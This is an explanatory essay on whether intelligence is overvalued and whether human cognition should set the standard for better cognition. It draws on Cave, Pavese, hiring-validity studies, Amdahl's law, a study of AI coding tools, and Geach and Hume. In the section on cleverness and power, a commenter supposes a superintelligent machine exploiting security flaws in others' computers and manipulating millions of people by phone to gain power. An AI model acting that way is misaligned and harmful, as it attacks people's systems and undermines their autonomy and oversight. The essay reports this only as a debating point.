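# The "intelligence fetish" and whether human intelligence sets the standard for better cognition

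## What is meant by an "intelligence fetish"?

An "intelligence fetish" is the alleged habit of valuing intelligence, especially the kind one has oneself, beyond what it achieves. The phrase is an accusation with no agreed technical meaning. Critics have used it against technologists who credit intelligence with everything civilisation has produced, and against a charitable movement that they say looks for cleverness and neglects other traits. They often also complain that people rank all other minds by how closely they resemble the human mind.

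Cognition is any processing of information that guides what a system does, whether or not it resembles human thought. A honeybee finding its way back to the hive and a chess program both have cognition in this sense. Intelligence is roughly the ability to solve problems or reach goals across many situations, though scholars dispute this definition. According to Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder*, researchers pressed to define intelligence tend to point to more manageable skills, such as planning, abstraction or recognising oneself in a mirror, and then disagree about which skill shows intelligence best.

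The accusation of an "intelligence fetish" combines three claims that need separate treatment. The first is that people value intelligence more than it deserves. The second is that people use human intelligence as the standard for ranking other minds. In the third, critics attribute to their opponents the belief that a system must think like a person to be of any use.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. A headteacher may think that schools reward cleverness too much and have no opinion about how intelligent octopuses are. An engineer may value intelligence above everything else and still build machines that work nothing like a brain.

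In practice writers mix the value of intelligence with how it is measured. In *What's so great about human intelligence?*, Gregg (2022) observes that researchers have usually compared other species' cognition with that of humans, on the unspoken assumption that intelligence is a good thing. He then asks whether thinking like a human is so great in evolutionary terms. These are separate issues, because a biologist could score chimpanzees and honeybees on a human scale and still doubt that a high score does an animal much good.

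The use of humans as the standard is easiest to see in the vocabulary of artificial intelligence. People often describe "artificial general intelligence" as roughly human-level and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that exceed humans in practically every domain, a scheme that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* sets out and then criticises. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains that general definitions of the field rely either on human "intelligence", which she calls ill-defined and traces to race science, or on a vague likeness to people. She asks whether a system qualifies once it can do something that only people could do before, or only when it can do anything people can do. Both tests require first deciding what counts as something people can do.

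An article in Skeptic magazine criticizes the belief about usefulness. It argues that computers need not think the way humans do, just as submarines do not swim the way fish do. It also gives the example of a spider with human-level intelligence, which would spin better webs and would not start acting like a person. The example drops the human pattern of thought but still uses the human level to measure intelligence, which shows how easily someone can reject one of these claims and keep another.

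### A word that describes and praises

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, criticizes the "fetishization of intelligence" and describes its history. He treats intelligence as what moral philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, because calling an act cruel means that someone caused suffering and also condemns them for it. "Good" is thin by comparison, because calling something good praises it but conveys almost nothing about what it is like.

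Like "cruel", "intelligent" both describes and evaluates, but its evaluation is positive. A teacher who calls a child intelligent says something about how the child handles problems and also compliments the child. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, says one use of the word in schools is as a reward, to encourage pupils. She thinks educators should avoid "intelligence", much as they avoid "stupid". The word can also express a judgment about animals' value. Gatley suggests that people are generally willing to eat cows but not chimpanzees because they think of chimpanzees as more intelligent.

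A thick concept can lead people to accept praise along with a description, without anyone arguing for the praise. When they learn that one person scores higher than another on a test, some people will conclude that the first person is worth more. Cave's history is largely about people making that leap, often on purpose. He examines the concept's political uses and leaves aside what intelligence is. Older notions such as "the faculty of reason" count as related concepts if they name a higher mental faculty that people can have in greater or lesser amounts. These differences in amount are crucial because nobody can build a hierarchy on something that everyone has equally.

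He starts with Plato, who proposed in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule, and listed a good memory and quickness to learn among their qualifications. This was a radical suggestion at the time. Plato's pupil Aristotle instead used mental ability to defend existing arrangements. He argued that those who possess reason are marked out from birth to rule those who lack it, and applied this to masters and slaves, men and women, and humans and other animals.

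According to Cave, this view was far from dominant for most of the next two thousand years. Christian Europe valued piety over mental aptitude, and monarchs claimed their thrones from God or from their parents. He thinks the view became more influential from the seventeenth century onwards for mainly political reasons. The theory that some people are born to rule suited both republicans, who wanted talent to replace heredity as the basis for power, and colonial powers, who wanted to justify conquest.

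Scientists then tried to measure mental ability, first by measuring skulls, but this approach had failed by the middle of the nineteenth century because the evidence did not support it. Francis Galton, an English scientist, published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 to show that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. He also coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock through breeding. The word "intelligence" was fairly obscure in English until the late nineteenth century, and its spread was part of the same movement.

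In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together the first test resembling a modern IQ test, a set of short, varied tasks to find children who were so far behind that they needed special education. A group of American psychologists, who were active eugenicists, adapted it to rank people finely, which Binet had not designed it to do. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916, and the group tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. In 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the army data to rank racial groups by intelligence, but he later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

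This history shows that the praise built into the word "intelligence" has long served political purposes, so it is reasonable to ask what a claim about someone's intelligence describes before accepting the ranking that comes with it. The history does not prove that the tests measure nothing, or that the ability they measure is worthless, since people can abuse a sound measurement. Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and he does not propose dropping the word "intelligence".

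Cave's example of fetishization proper is a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark directed, repeated the claim and collected some 8,000 signatures. Cave replies that for most of the last two millennia people would very likely have thought this plainly false. In the eighteenth century, people valued industriousness and frugality most. Even Galton thought that achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability. Ian Deary, in an introduction to intelligence research, grants that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, charisma or altruism. The 2014 claim could be true if "intelligence" covers every human talent, but it would then be almost trivial.

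Cave adds that the habit does harm. He cites an American study that found fewer women and African Americans in academic disciplines whose members stress "brilliance". This is a correlation, and he allows for several explanations: members of these disciplines may be biased, women may suffer from the stereotype itself, or women may decide that such fields are not for them.

*Against the smarts fetish* makes a milder version of the charge. It was posted on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The post accepts that smarts matter greatly and that IQ predicts various achievements. It compares smarts to vitamin C, which everyone needs, but not at the expense of other vitamins. Commenters reasonably objected that a list of other valuable traits is no evidence that anyone overrates this one. The vitamin comparison explains how overemphasis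 could do damage, but doesn't show that smarts are overemphasized. The author's main evidence, offered in reply, was a personal impression of how often smarts come up in conversations about careers and hiring.

In another online argument, about how much a superintelligent machine could accomplish, one participant made a narrower accusation, that people fetishize the intelligence of those similar enough to themselves. This accusation came with arguments that better thinking changes the world less than its admirers suppose, but it is a separate claim. If it is right, people who overvalue intelligence are judging it by a human standard, and they would not admire a mind that solved hard problems in an unfamiliar way.

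In *Valuing intelligence*, Kuhn uses "intelligence" to mean performance on a cluster of cognitive tasks whose scores correlate. He is sure that most people, if asked, would deny that raw cognitive ability is valuable in itself. But they value good writing, successful careers and funny jokes, all of which correlate with intelligence, so it is hard for an observer to tell sensible admiration for these results from a fetish for the ability.

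### The human as judge and the human as model

Anyone who calls intelligence overvalued, or who wants a better measure of cognition than human intelligence, needs a standard of their own. For example, a chess program may win more games than a chess teacher, but the teacher may explain her moves more clearly. We can't say which has the better cognition until we decide whether winning or explaining counts. Such a standard is normative, meaning that it is a rule for how thinking ought to go rather than a description of how it does go.

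One natural proposal is that goals set the standard. In *Intelligence Socialism*, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese holds that the goal of a behaviour determines what counts as success, so an investor's behaviour is intelligent only if it serves the investor's goal of maximising utility. This works well within a single goal, but it helps less in comparing an investor with a poet, or a person with a honeybee, because someone must then decide which goals matter and how much.

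People can play two different roles in a standard. They can choose its criteria, or their own performance can be the model to match. For a pocket calculator, they only choose the criteria, which are correct sums, speed and a low price. They would reject a calculator that added at human speed and sometimes forgot to carry the one.

So people judge calculators without being the model for them. Treating the human as judge means that human evaluation decides which cognition is better, while treating the human as model means that cognition is better the more it resembles human cognition, or exceeds it in human ways. Both claims are anthropocentric because they take human beings as the reference point. But the calculator shows that the first doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the first either. A believer might hold that God made the human mind as the pattern for all minds, so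 that a more human-like mind would be better even if every human being preferred something else.

The submarine comparison is an objection to treating humans as the model for better cognition, but not to treating them as its judges, since people are the ones who want the submarine to go somewhere. Critics of the human standard therefore need to say which of these roles they are attacking. A more ambitious version of the claim about judging is the appreciation account, on which one piece of cognition is better than another if and only if suitable human judges would appreciate it as better.

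### Narrow and wide definitions

People who agree to judge intelligence by a human standard may still disagree about which abilities count. A narrow definition includes only abstract and verbal abilities, while a wide one also includes skills such as carpentry and tennis. Pavese calls the narrow view "elitism" and the wide view "socialism", and she defends the wide view.

She argues that the tests were elitist from the beginning. Binet's tests and their Stanford successors examined verbal, logical and mathematical skill, and the rival Wechsler scales rested on the same assumptions. None of them, she says, tested manual dexterity or motor coordination. The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued for "practical intelligence", which covered solving everyday problems, managing and getting on with people, but still left out dancing and working with one's hands. Howard Gardner included bodily skill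 among his seven intelligences, but many psychologists replied that he was describing aptitudes or motor skills rather than intelligence.

Ordinary speech shows the same tendency. Pavese observes that people readily infer that someone is a genius from "she is a maths genius", but are much less inclined to do so from "she is a soccer genius". Her web searches returned 5.4 million results for "manual dexterity" and fewer than 80,000 for "manual intelligence".

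Elitists favour skills that are theoretical or intellectual over those that are practical and bodily. Pavese calls a skill theoretical if it aims at truth or knowledge, and intellectual if a person can exercise it without moving a muscle. Chess is intellectual because one can play it in one's head, but it is not theoretical because the aim is to win. Strong elitists think that only the favoured skills are intelligent, while moderate elitists think that those skills are especially intelligent.

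She starts her case against the strong view with a definition that many philosophers and cognitive scientists already use: intelligent behaviour serves a goal, changes appropriately when circumstances change, and reflects learning from experience. This definition does not restrict intelligence to one species, or to living things. Expert bodily skill meets all three conditions. Climbers, for example, solve routes they have had little time to inspect, and workers in one study of cigar rolling were still getting faster after seven years and more than ten million cigars.

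Pavese acknowledges that behaviour may be too weak a basis for attributing intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that finds every sensible response in a gigantic look-up table. It might pass the behavioural test, yet it hardly seems intelligent. Pavese replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that similar effects usually have similar causes. If two kinds of skilled behaviour look alike, then, similar mental processes probably produce them. She presents the argument as inductive, so it supports this conclusion without proving it.

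She also considers an explicitly anthropocentric argument for elitism: only humans have language, so language and the skills that depend on it must be the especially intelligent ones. She replies that humans also stand out in toolmaking and in athletic skills that depend on training and invention, such as the high jump. This reply is effective against anyone who singles out language, but it still argues from what humans are good at, so it changes which skills count as especially intelligent while keeping humans as the standard.

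A last objection is that the dispute is only about a word. "Intelligence" comes from the Latin for "to understand", and the philosopher of education Michael Hand holds that extending it to non-theoretical activities changes the subject. Pavese answers that if the same kinds of cognitive structure underlie theoretical and non-theoretical skills, the wide use reflects a real division in nature and the narrow one is arbitrary. She also thinks the question is one of fairness, because people value what is intelligent above what is not, other things being equal, so an arbitrary boundary around the word distributes esteem arbitrarily.

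What the charge of fetishism means also depends on how broadly intelligence is defined. If a critic says that employers overvalue intelligence because they choose people with high test scores over people with skilled hands, the
complaint on the narrow definition is that employers regard intelligence too highly. On Pavese's definition, the same employers are failing to recognise the intelligence of the people with skilled hands.

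## Is intelligence valued beyond what it achieves?

Anyone who says that people overvalue intelligence has to say what intelligence achieves and then show that its admirers expect more. An essay that attempted this started the online argument in which the essayist accused people of fetishizing the intelligence of those similar to themselves. The essay concerns "conceptual" intelligence, the kind of thinking that people can easily put into words, code or mathematics, and leaves out the unconscious processing behind sight or movement. The essayist suspects that people who think a lot about AI overvalue conceptual thinking because it is what they do best.

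The main argument is that projects are often held up by something other than thinking. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, can run only a limited number of experiments a day and store a limited amount of data. A perfect intelligence analysing their results might still have to wait four days for a shipment of the metal niobium, and then another month for the money to buy more. The essayist grants that understanding nature better eventually makes laboratories and supply chains faster, but people gain that understanding through further rounds of experiments, which also take time.

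The essayist also uses history to question whether intelligence is the key to progress. In the first half of the twentieth century, theoretical science drew on perhaps a few hundred thousand relatively rich European and American men. The pool has since grown to billions, and the essayist estimates a hundredfold increase even after allowing for poor childhoods and discrimination. Yet the essayist considers physics fairly stagnant over the past seventy years, with most of the exceptions coming from large, expensive experiments. The human brain has also changed little since Aristotle's time, so if intelligence were the key, we might expect the industrial revolution to have started in Athens or Rome.

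These historical arguments are weaker than they look. Physicists presumably solved the easier problems first, so each discovery may take more intelligence than the one before. Without the extra physicists, progress might have slowed even more. This would still mean that intelligence has diminishing returns, and one commenter who disagreed with much of the essay admitted that the historical pace of science needs explaining. The argument about Rome only shows that intelligence isn't enough for an industrial revolution. Intelligence could still be necessary for one, as oxygen is for fire.

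### Cleverness and power

The essayist thinks that power has little to do with intelligence either. Suppose a king leaves his throne to the bravest and cleverest of his ten sons. Among his hundred million subjects, a million are braver and cleverer than that son, but none of them had a chance of becoming king. Someone who looked only at the ten princes would conclude that cleverness leads to power, when being a prince mattered far more. Similarly, a superintelligent trader who was 20 percent better than anyone on Wall Street might still lose to a bank with inside information and influence over the regulators.

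A commenter replied that a superintelligent machine would need only an internet connection to find security flaws in other people's computers, or to hold millions of persuasive phone conversations at once. The essayist expected defenders to have equally good machines by then, which would make intelligence useful only in contests against other intelligence. Even if that is right, a side without such a machine would lose, so people can have good reason to want one even if the advantage cancels out once everyone has it.

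The two sides also disagreed about what hiring shows. The essayist argued that the best programmers and mathematicians mostly work for internet companies, while universities and firms that study the physical world seem to care less about raw intelligence. A commenter replied that salaries reflect how much extra revenue a slightly cleverer employee brings in. The commenter added that universities can pay less because many clever people want to be professors, so their lower salaries don't show that they place little value on intelligence.

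Another commenter cited Bill Gates and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, as highly intelligent men who became very rich or very powerful. The essayist replied that intelligence and success may go together because both have the same causes, such as a healthy and wealthy childhood. A few famous examples can't settle whether intelligence itself leads to success. Studies of ordinary employees are better evidence because they include people who do badly at their jobs, but they don't rule out shared causes either.

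### Test scores and job performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between its scores and later job performance, which is usually measured by supervisors' ratings. Zero means the scores predict nothing, and one means they predict performance perfectly. A widely cited 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of cognitive ability tests at .51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that this figure and many others like it were too high.

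Hunter arrived at .51 by correcting an average observed correlation of .28 twice. The first correction, for unreliable ratings, raised the figure to .36. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and this noise makes any real relationship between test scores and performance look weaker than it is.

The second correction, for range restriction, raised the correlation to .51. If a firm hires only people with high scores, it never finds out how the low scorers would have done. The correlation among those hired will then understate how useful the test was for choosing among all the applicants.

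Sackett and colleagues accept this reasoning but argue that it hardly applied to these studies, because the employers had hired people by other means, such as interviews, without using the test scores. This narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the hiring method correlates with the test, and the highest such correlations the researchers could find were about .50. At that level, if an employer hires more than one applicant in ten, employees' scores will be at least 90 percent as spread out as applicants' scores. Hunter had assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, which would require a correlation of .80 or more.

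The researchers therefore dropped the second correction. They combined two large sets of American studies, 779 in all, with two reviews of European research. The uncorrected averages in these four sets ranged from .21 to .29, and the combined estimate was .31 after correcting for unreliable ratings. Squaring a validity gives the share of the differences in rated performance that the scores account for, so this share fell from about 26 percent to about 10 percent. Structured interviews, which use a set format for questions and scoring, had the highest estimate, at .42.

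Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, applied the new, lower estimates to how employers combine hiring methods. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that correcting for range restriction is appropriate even in studies of current employees, and denied that cognitive tests are much less valid than earlier reports said. Sackett's team concedes that many of the studies probably had some range restriction, so .31 may be slightly too low.

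Other critics object that the new estimate ignores how complex a job is. Hunter's figure came only from jobs of medium complexity, whereas Sackett's team included every level because the figures for other hiring methods also cover all jobs. That seems fair for comparing hiring methods, but an employer filling a particular post would want the figure for similar jobs.

If the lower figure is right, psychologists overrated cognitive tests for a generation. A statistical mistake is enough to explain the overestimate without an intelligence fetish, because the same kind of correction also inflated other estimates. Removing it from the older data cuts the figure for cognitive tests from .51 to .36 and the figure for structured interviews by almost the same amount, from .51 to .37.

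The studies also can't show how much intelligence is worth in general. They define it narrowly and measure performance by the opinion of a boss, who may not appreciate an employee with an awkward but valuable idea. They also compare employees only with one another. Differences in eyesight may do little to predict which licensed drivers are best, since all of them see well enough to get a licence, but nobody can drive blind. Similarly, even with a validity of .31 among people who can all talk, plan and follow instructions, their jobs could be impossible without intelligence.

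### Comparing species instead of people

Several commenters thought the essayist had made the wrong comparison. One quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, who uses "intelligence" for what distinguishes humans from other animals. On his view, the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between an amoeba and a human. He answers the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that human intelligence invented guns.

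Yudkowsky defines intelligence broadly. He counts social skills, enthusiasm and musical talent as cognitive, and points out that social skills are in the brain. Under this definition, the story of the king can't show what intelligence contributes to power, just as a race between cars can't show what engines contribute to speed, because all ten princes and all hundred million subjects are human, with no chimpanzee for comparison.

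This is a strong reply to the essayist's most extreme statement, that intelligence may not be very useful except in small cases such as chess. It gives less support to the idea that more intelligence would bring similar gains again. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in their hands, their language and the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations. If "intelligence" covers all these differences, it is almost trivial that intelligence made the difference, which was Cave's complaint about crediting it with the whole of civilisation. If the word covers only some of them, someone still has to show how much those contributed.

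The essayist answered that human intelligence filled one evolutionary niche, which doesn't prove that more of it would be better. Bears do well because they are strong, eat many kinds of food and can survive for a long time without eating, but a bear three times the size wouldn't necessarily do better. Cockroaches have been prospering by the standards that matter to them, and they will probably outlive us.

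The bear is the better of these examples because it explains why an advantage might stop growing. But it is only an analogy, and a designed machine wouldn't have to find enough food to support a bigger body. The cockroach example is off topic, because the essay was about power over nature and society, and cockroaches have very little power over either. They are successful if success means survival, but people who admire intelligence usually want more than to survive.

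Gregg also judges intelligence by evolutionary success, and he suspects that human intelligence may harm our species. He begins with the ability to understand causes. In experiments, crows become nervous when a stick suddenly pokes out of a hole in a wall, unless they have just seen a person go behind the wall. Crows that saw the person apparently infer that the person is moving the stick. Gregg thinks this ability helps crows find food, but he doubts that it matters much. A dog that hides under the bed when she sees lightning will do so whether she understands that lightning causes thunder or has only learned that thunder follows lightning.

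In humans, reasoning about causes led to medicine and engineering, and also to weapons of mass destruction and the climate emergency. Gregg says that other human abilities can also do harm. Language makes it easy to lie, the ability to work out what others believe allows cult leaders to manipulate their followers, and societies have used moral reasoning to justify genocide. Chickens have a pecking order and dozens of different calls, and he doubts that a more human-like language would make them more successful.

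These abilities may be important to humans even though most animals get by without them, just as wings are important to birds. To show a net loss, Gregg would need to weigh the harms he lists against the benefits, and the catastrophe he fears may never happen. His argument also conflicts with the essayist's, because intelligence could hardly endanger a whole species unless it gave that species enormous power. If Gregg is right, people who admire intelligence are correct about how much it can do but wrong to assume that the results will be good.

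### How much faster can better thinking make things?

One commenter who had some sympathy for the essay compared its main argument to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, and that better thinking can't shorten a fraction *x* of it. If the rest goes *s* times as fast, the job takes *x* + (1 − *x*)/*s*, so the total speed-up is

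1 / (*x* + (1 − *x*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/*x* without ever exceeding it. (The commenter gave the limit as 1/(1 − *x*), which is correct only if *x* is the part that thinking *can* speed up.)

Suppose a research project lasts 100 days, with 40 days of waiting for shipments and machines and 60 days of thinking, so *x* is 0.4. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would finish in 46 days, a little over twice as quickly. Infinitely fast thinking would save only six more days, because the 40 days of waiting would remain, so the project could never go more than 2.5 times as fast.

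The usual reply is that better thinking also makes *x* smaller. Clever researchers might find a closer supplier of niobium, or design an experiment that doesn't need any. If they cut the waiting from 40 days to 10, the limit rises from 2.5 to 10. Another commenter suggested defining intelligence as the ability to search a large pool of strategies and pick a good one. On that definition, a more intelligent agent would be more likely to find a way around any given delay. The essayist objected that the hard part is usually generating new possibilities rather than choosing among them. But generating possibilities is also thinking, so this objection only works against a narrow definition of intelligence.

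How small could *x* become? Yudkowsky has suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The commenter who brought up Amdahl's law was not very convinced. Even if such a mind thought of general relativity, three frames of a falling apple would fit Newton's theory just as well, and the mind would have to wait for other observations to decide between them. So better thinking can reduce the number of observations a scientist needs, but not always to zero.

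The essayist thought nobody could test any of this yet, and guessed that people believe in the power of intelligence because they learned as children to value good grades. That may be true of some of them, but how they came to hold the belief wouldn't show that it is false.

Intelligence can be very valuable even if the speed-up is limited. Making all of science 2.5 times as fast would be one of the largest changes in its history. Amdahl's law also only compares times for the same job, so it leaves out discoveries that slower thinkers would never make. Some gains don't need discoveries. One commenter argued that machines able to do human work could use existing technology to bring the whole world up to the living standards of rich countries.

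### Faster coding and finished software

Programming lets us see what happens when one part of a job that is mostly thinking suddenly speeds up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who adopted AI coding tools with similarly active programmers from one year earlier, because many who seem not to use AI in the same year may be using it privately. They tracked the work at each stage, from lines of code to "commits" (saved batches of changes) to releases (packaged versions of a program).

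Two kinds of tool show the pattern most clearly. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, while interactive agents write and edit code under the programmer's supervision. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 20% |

The researchers also looked at agents that work on their own for long periods. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rose by about 180 percent and releases by about 30 percent.

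Nobody assigned the tools at random, so part of the increase could come from programmers adopting them just as they were getting busier. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two non-AI products. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23 percent. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy periods, most of the 109 percent increase for interactive agents would remain.

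Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between code and releases with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing the code. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of that effort. A value below one means that code and effort mostly have to increase together. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, although they describe the model as highly stylised.

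They relate their model to a formula by the economist Charles Jones, in which fully automating tasks that make up a share *s* of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, with *s* as the part that can speed up. If *s* is one half, output can at most double. The limit is much stricter at an elasticity of 0.25. If code and human effort counted equally at the next stage, an infinite supply of code would then raise output there by only 26 percent.

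People also have to want the finished software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But together, each month's new apps still received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have time to find and try them, but the data don't show which.

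The study is good evidence that speeding up one activity can have a much smaller effect on the final result. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because commits measure how much programmers do rather than how well they think. Unlike the shipment of niobium, reviewing code, fitting it together and deciding whether a program is ready are mostly thinking, so much of what held the programmers up was a shortage of human judgment. This makes that kind of intelligence look more valuable, at least until machines can supply it. Users' attention is also a bottleneck, but smarter programmers can't give users more time.

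The part of the job that AI can't speed up seems to be shrinking. Autocomplete only helps with writing code, while newer agents also help prepare changes for review. The estimated effect on releases was about twice as large for interactive agents as for autocomplete, though both estimates are fairly imprecise. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as tools take over later stages, but their data end in early 2026, about a year after the first widely used agents appeared.

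## Is it circular to measure better cognition by human appreciation?

Much of the evidence about what intelligence achieves depends on somebody's opinion. Supervisors rated the employees in the hiring studies, and iPhone users rated the apps. Anyone who wanted to do without such opinions would need another way to tell good thinking from bad, and there is a simple argument that no other way exists:

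1. Anyone who calls one piece of cognition better than another is applying a standard.
2. Standards come from evaluators.
3. The only evaluators whose standards we can apply are human.
4. Therefore, better cognition is whatever humans appreciate as better.

The conclusion is the simplest form of the appreciation account. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued similarly that human intuitions set the rules of good reasoning, but the argument here covers all cognition, including a honeybee's.

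The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. "Standards come from evaluators" could mean that people choose what to measure, or that something meets a standard whenever people react to it in the right way. People chose the metre, but their opinions don't affect whether Mont Blanc is taller than Ben Nevis. Similarly, if people decide to judge doctors by the accuracy of their diagnoses, the number of correct diagnoses may not depend on what anyone thinks of the doctors. The argument would then show that humans choose the standard, but it would still need to show that human reactions determine what meets it.

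The phrase "whose standards we can apply" also shows less than it seems to, because a standard isn't about people just because people apply it. The argument that everyone is selfish because all of a person's desires are their own has the same kind of flaw. If a woman wishes for a stranger to recover from an illness, her wish is about the stranger even though it is hers.

### From human judges to human-like thinking

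Even if humans are the judges, better cognition doesn't have to be more like human cognition, as the example of the pocket calculator showed. That conclusion would need an extra premise, that people always prefer thinking that resembles their own. People may well *tend* to prefer familiar ways of thinking, but that would be a bias, which they can learn to correct for.

*What is intelligent life?*, an Aeon essay by the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam on how scholars define intelligence, comes close to making this mistake. They think intelligence depends on the observer, like a rainbow, which is real but exists only for someone standing at the right angle to the sun. People see intelligence when a creature achieves something they didn't expect, and stop seeing it once they can explain how the creature does it. This makes humans the judges of intelligence, but they also call intelligence "primarily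 a synonym for humanness", which makes humans the model for it too.

Surprise alone doesn't establish Desmond and Haslam's second claim. One of their examples is *Portia*, a jumping spider that plans a complicated route to its prey and follows it even when the prey is out of sight. People are surprised because they didn't expect a spider to use anything like a mental map. A method that no human would think of could surprise them just as much. Desmond and Haslam also argue that people who see an otter using tools tend to assume it has other human abilities, because these abilities develop together in children. This explains a common mistake about otters, but it doesn't show that "intelligent" means "human-like".

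The spider is also a problem for any account based on how people actually react. As Desmond and Haslam point out, the discovery didn't change what the spiders were doing. If intelligence simply meant surprising people, the spiders would have become intelligent when biologists first noticed their behaviour, and less so as biologists got used to it. A more plausible account would be based on how people *would* react under fixed conditions.

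### Judges, conditions and purposes

We can write this version of the appreciation account as a schema:

*x* is better than *y* for purpose *P* if and only if judges *J*, in conditions *C*, would prefer *x* to *y*.

The schema requires only that the judges would prefer *x* to *y* if they compared them, so nobody needs to have made the comparison. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) uses a similar template for redness and moral wrongness, with blanks for the kind of being that responds and the conditions in which it does so. We learn very little from the account until someone fills in the blanks, and two reasonable ways of filling them in can rank the same thinkers in opposite orders.

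Suppose two doctors treat the same kinds of patient. One is persuasive and gets 70 percent of his diagnoses right, while the other is curt and gets 90 percent of hers right. Let *P* be getting a correct diagnosis, and let the judges be patients who have just left the consulting room and don't know how their illness will turn out. Many of them would probably prefer the persuasive doctor. If *C* changes so that the judges can see what happened in a thousand of each doctor's cases, they would find about 300 mistakes by the persuasive doctor and 100 by the curt one, and they would prefer her, even though neither doctor's thinking has changed.

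The two verdicts are consistent because the judges were in different conditions each time, but anyone who uses the account has to choose between them. The natural choice is the later verdict, because the judges know more by then, though *C* still has to specify how much more. If they saw only ten outcomes for each doctor, the persuasive doctor would have the better record by luck about 7 percent of the time, and the two would tie about 12 percent.

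The choice of judges also matters. Other doctors might notice the flaws in the persuasive doctor's reasoning before any outcomes are known. But if they trained at the same medical school, they might make the same mistakes and find nothing wrong.

The purpose can also reverse the ranking. Suppose *P* is improving patients' health, and patients follow the persuasive doctor's advice 90 percent of the time but the curt doctor's only 60 percent of the time. Out of every 100 patients, the persuasive doctor gets 63 to take the right treatment and 27 to take a wrong one, while the curt doctor gets 54 to take the right treatment and 6 to take a wrong one. If wrong treatments are harmless, the persuasive doctor does more good. If a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, the curt doctor has the larger net benefit, 48 to 36. She does more good whenever a wrong treatment does more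 than about 43 percent as much harm as a right one does good.

Finding out which side of that point the doctors are on requires weighing, say, a week of nausea against a cured infection. Medical facts help, but they don't determine how bad nausea is compared with an infection. People's preferences matter much more here than in counting mistakes.

### Good for what, and according to whom?

The philosopher Peter Geach explained why an account like this needs a purpose. His 1956 paper *Good and Evil* contrasts "good" with adjectives such as "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, then together you know that it is a red car. But you couldn't learn that it was a *good* car by combining the facts that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big", since a big flea isn't a big animal. Geach concluded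 that nothing is simply good, and that a thing can only be a good example of some kind.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to rank cognition in general. Geach thought it was senseless to ask whether something was a good or bad "event", because the word is too empty to supply a standard. "Cognition" may be almost as empty, since it covers both a bee's flight home and a lawyer's closing speech.

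But Geach would have rejected the appreciation account. He pointed out that when people say a man has a good stomach, they aren't referring to anyone's taste in stomachs. Similarly, someone who understood cricket but didn't care about it could still explain what makes a pitch good for batting. Geach compared "good" to "the square of". There is no single number that you can multiply every number by to get its square, but each number still has a definite square. In the same way, different qualities make a knife good and a stomach good, but once we know the kind of thing being judged, whether it is good doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. If he is right, we can remove the judges from the schema once we know the purpose.

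This works well for the doctors because diagnosis has an obvious purpose, but it works less well for things without one. Geach admitted that getting from "man" to "good man" was much harder, though he thought it could be done. "Mind" seems more like "man" than like "stomach". Some philosophers also deny that "good" and "bad" always need a noun, since someone can think a nuclear missile is a bad thing without thinking it is a poor missile.

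The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume put much more weight on the judges. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he argued that the standard is the joint verdict of the best judges, who have strong sense and delicate feelings, improved by practice and comparison and free from prejudice. He rejected the common argument that a feeling makes no claim about the world, so it can't be wrong and everyone's taste is equally good. He thought nobody really believes this, because someone who thought the minor poet John Ogilby was as good as Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

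Hume explained what he meant by delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and say it's good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume added that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to prove.

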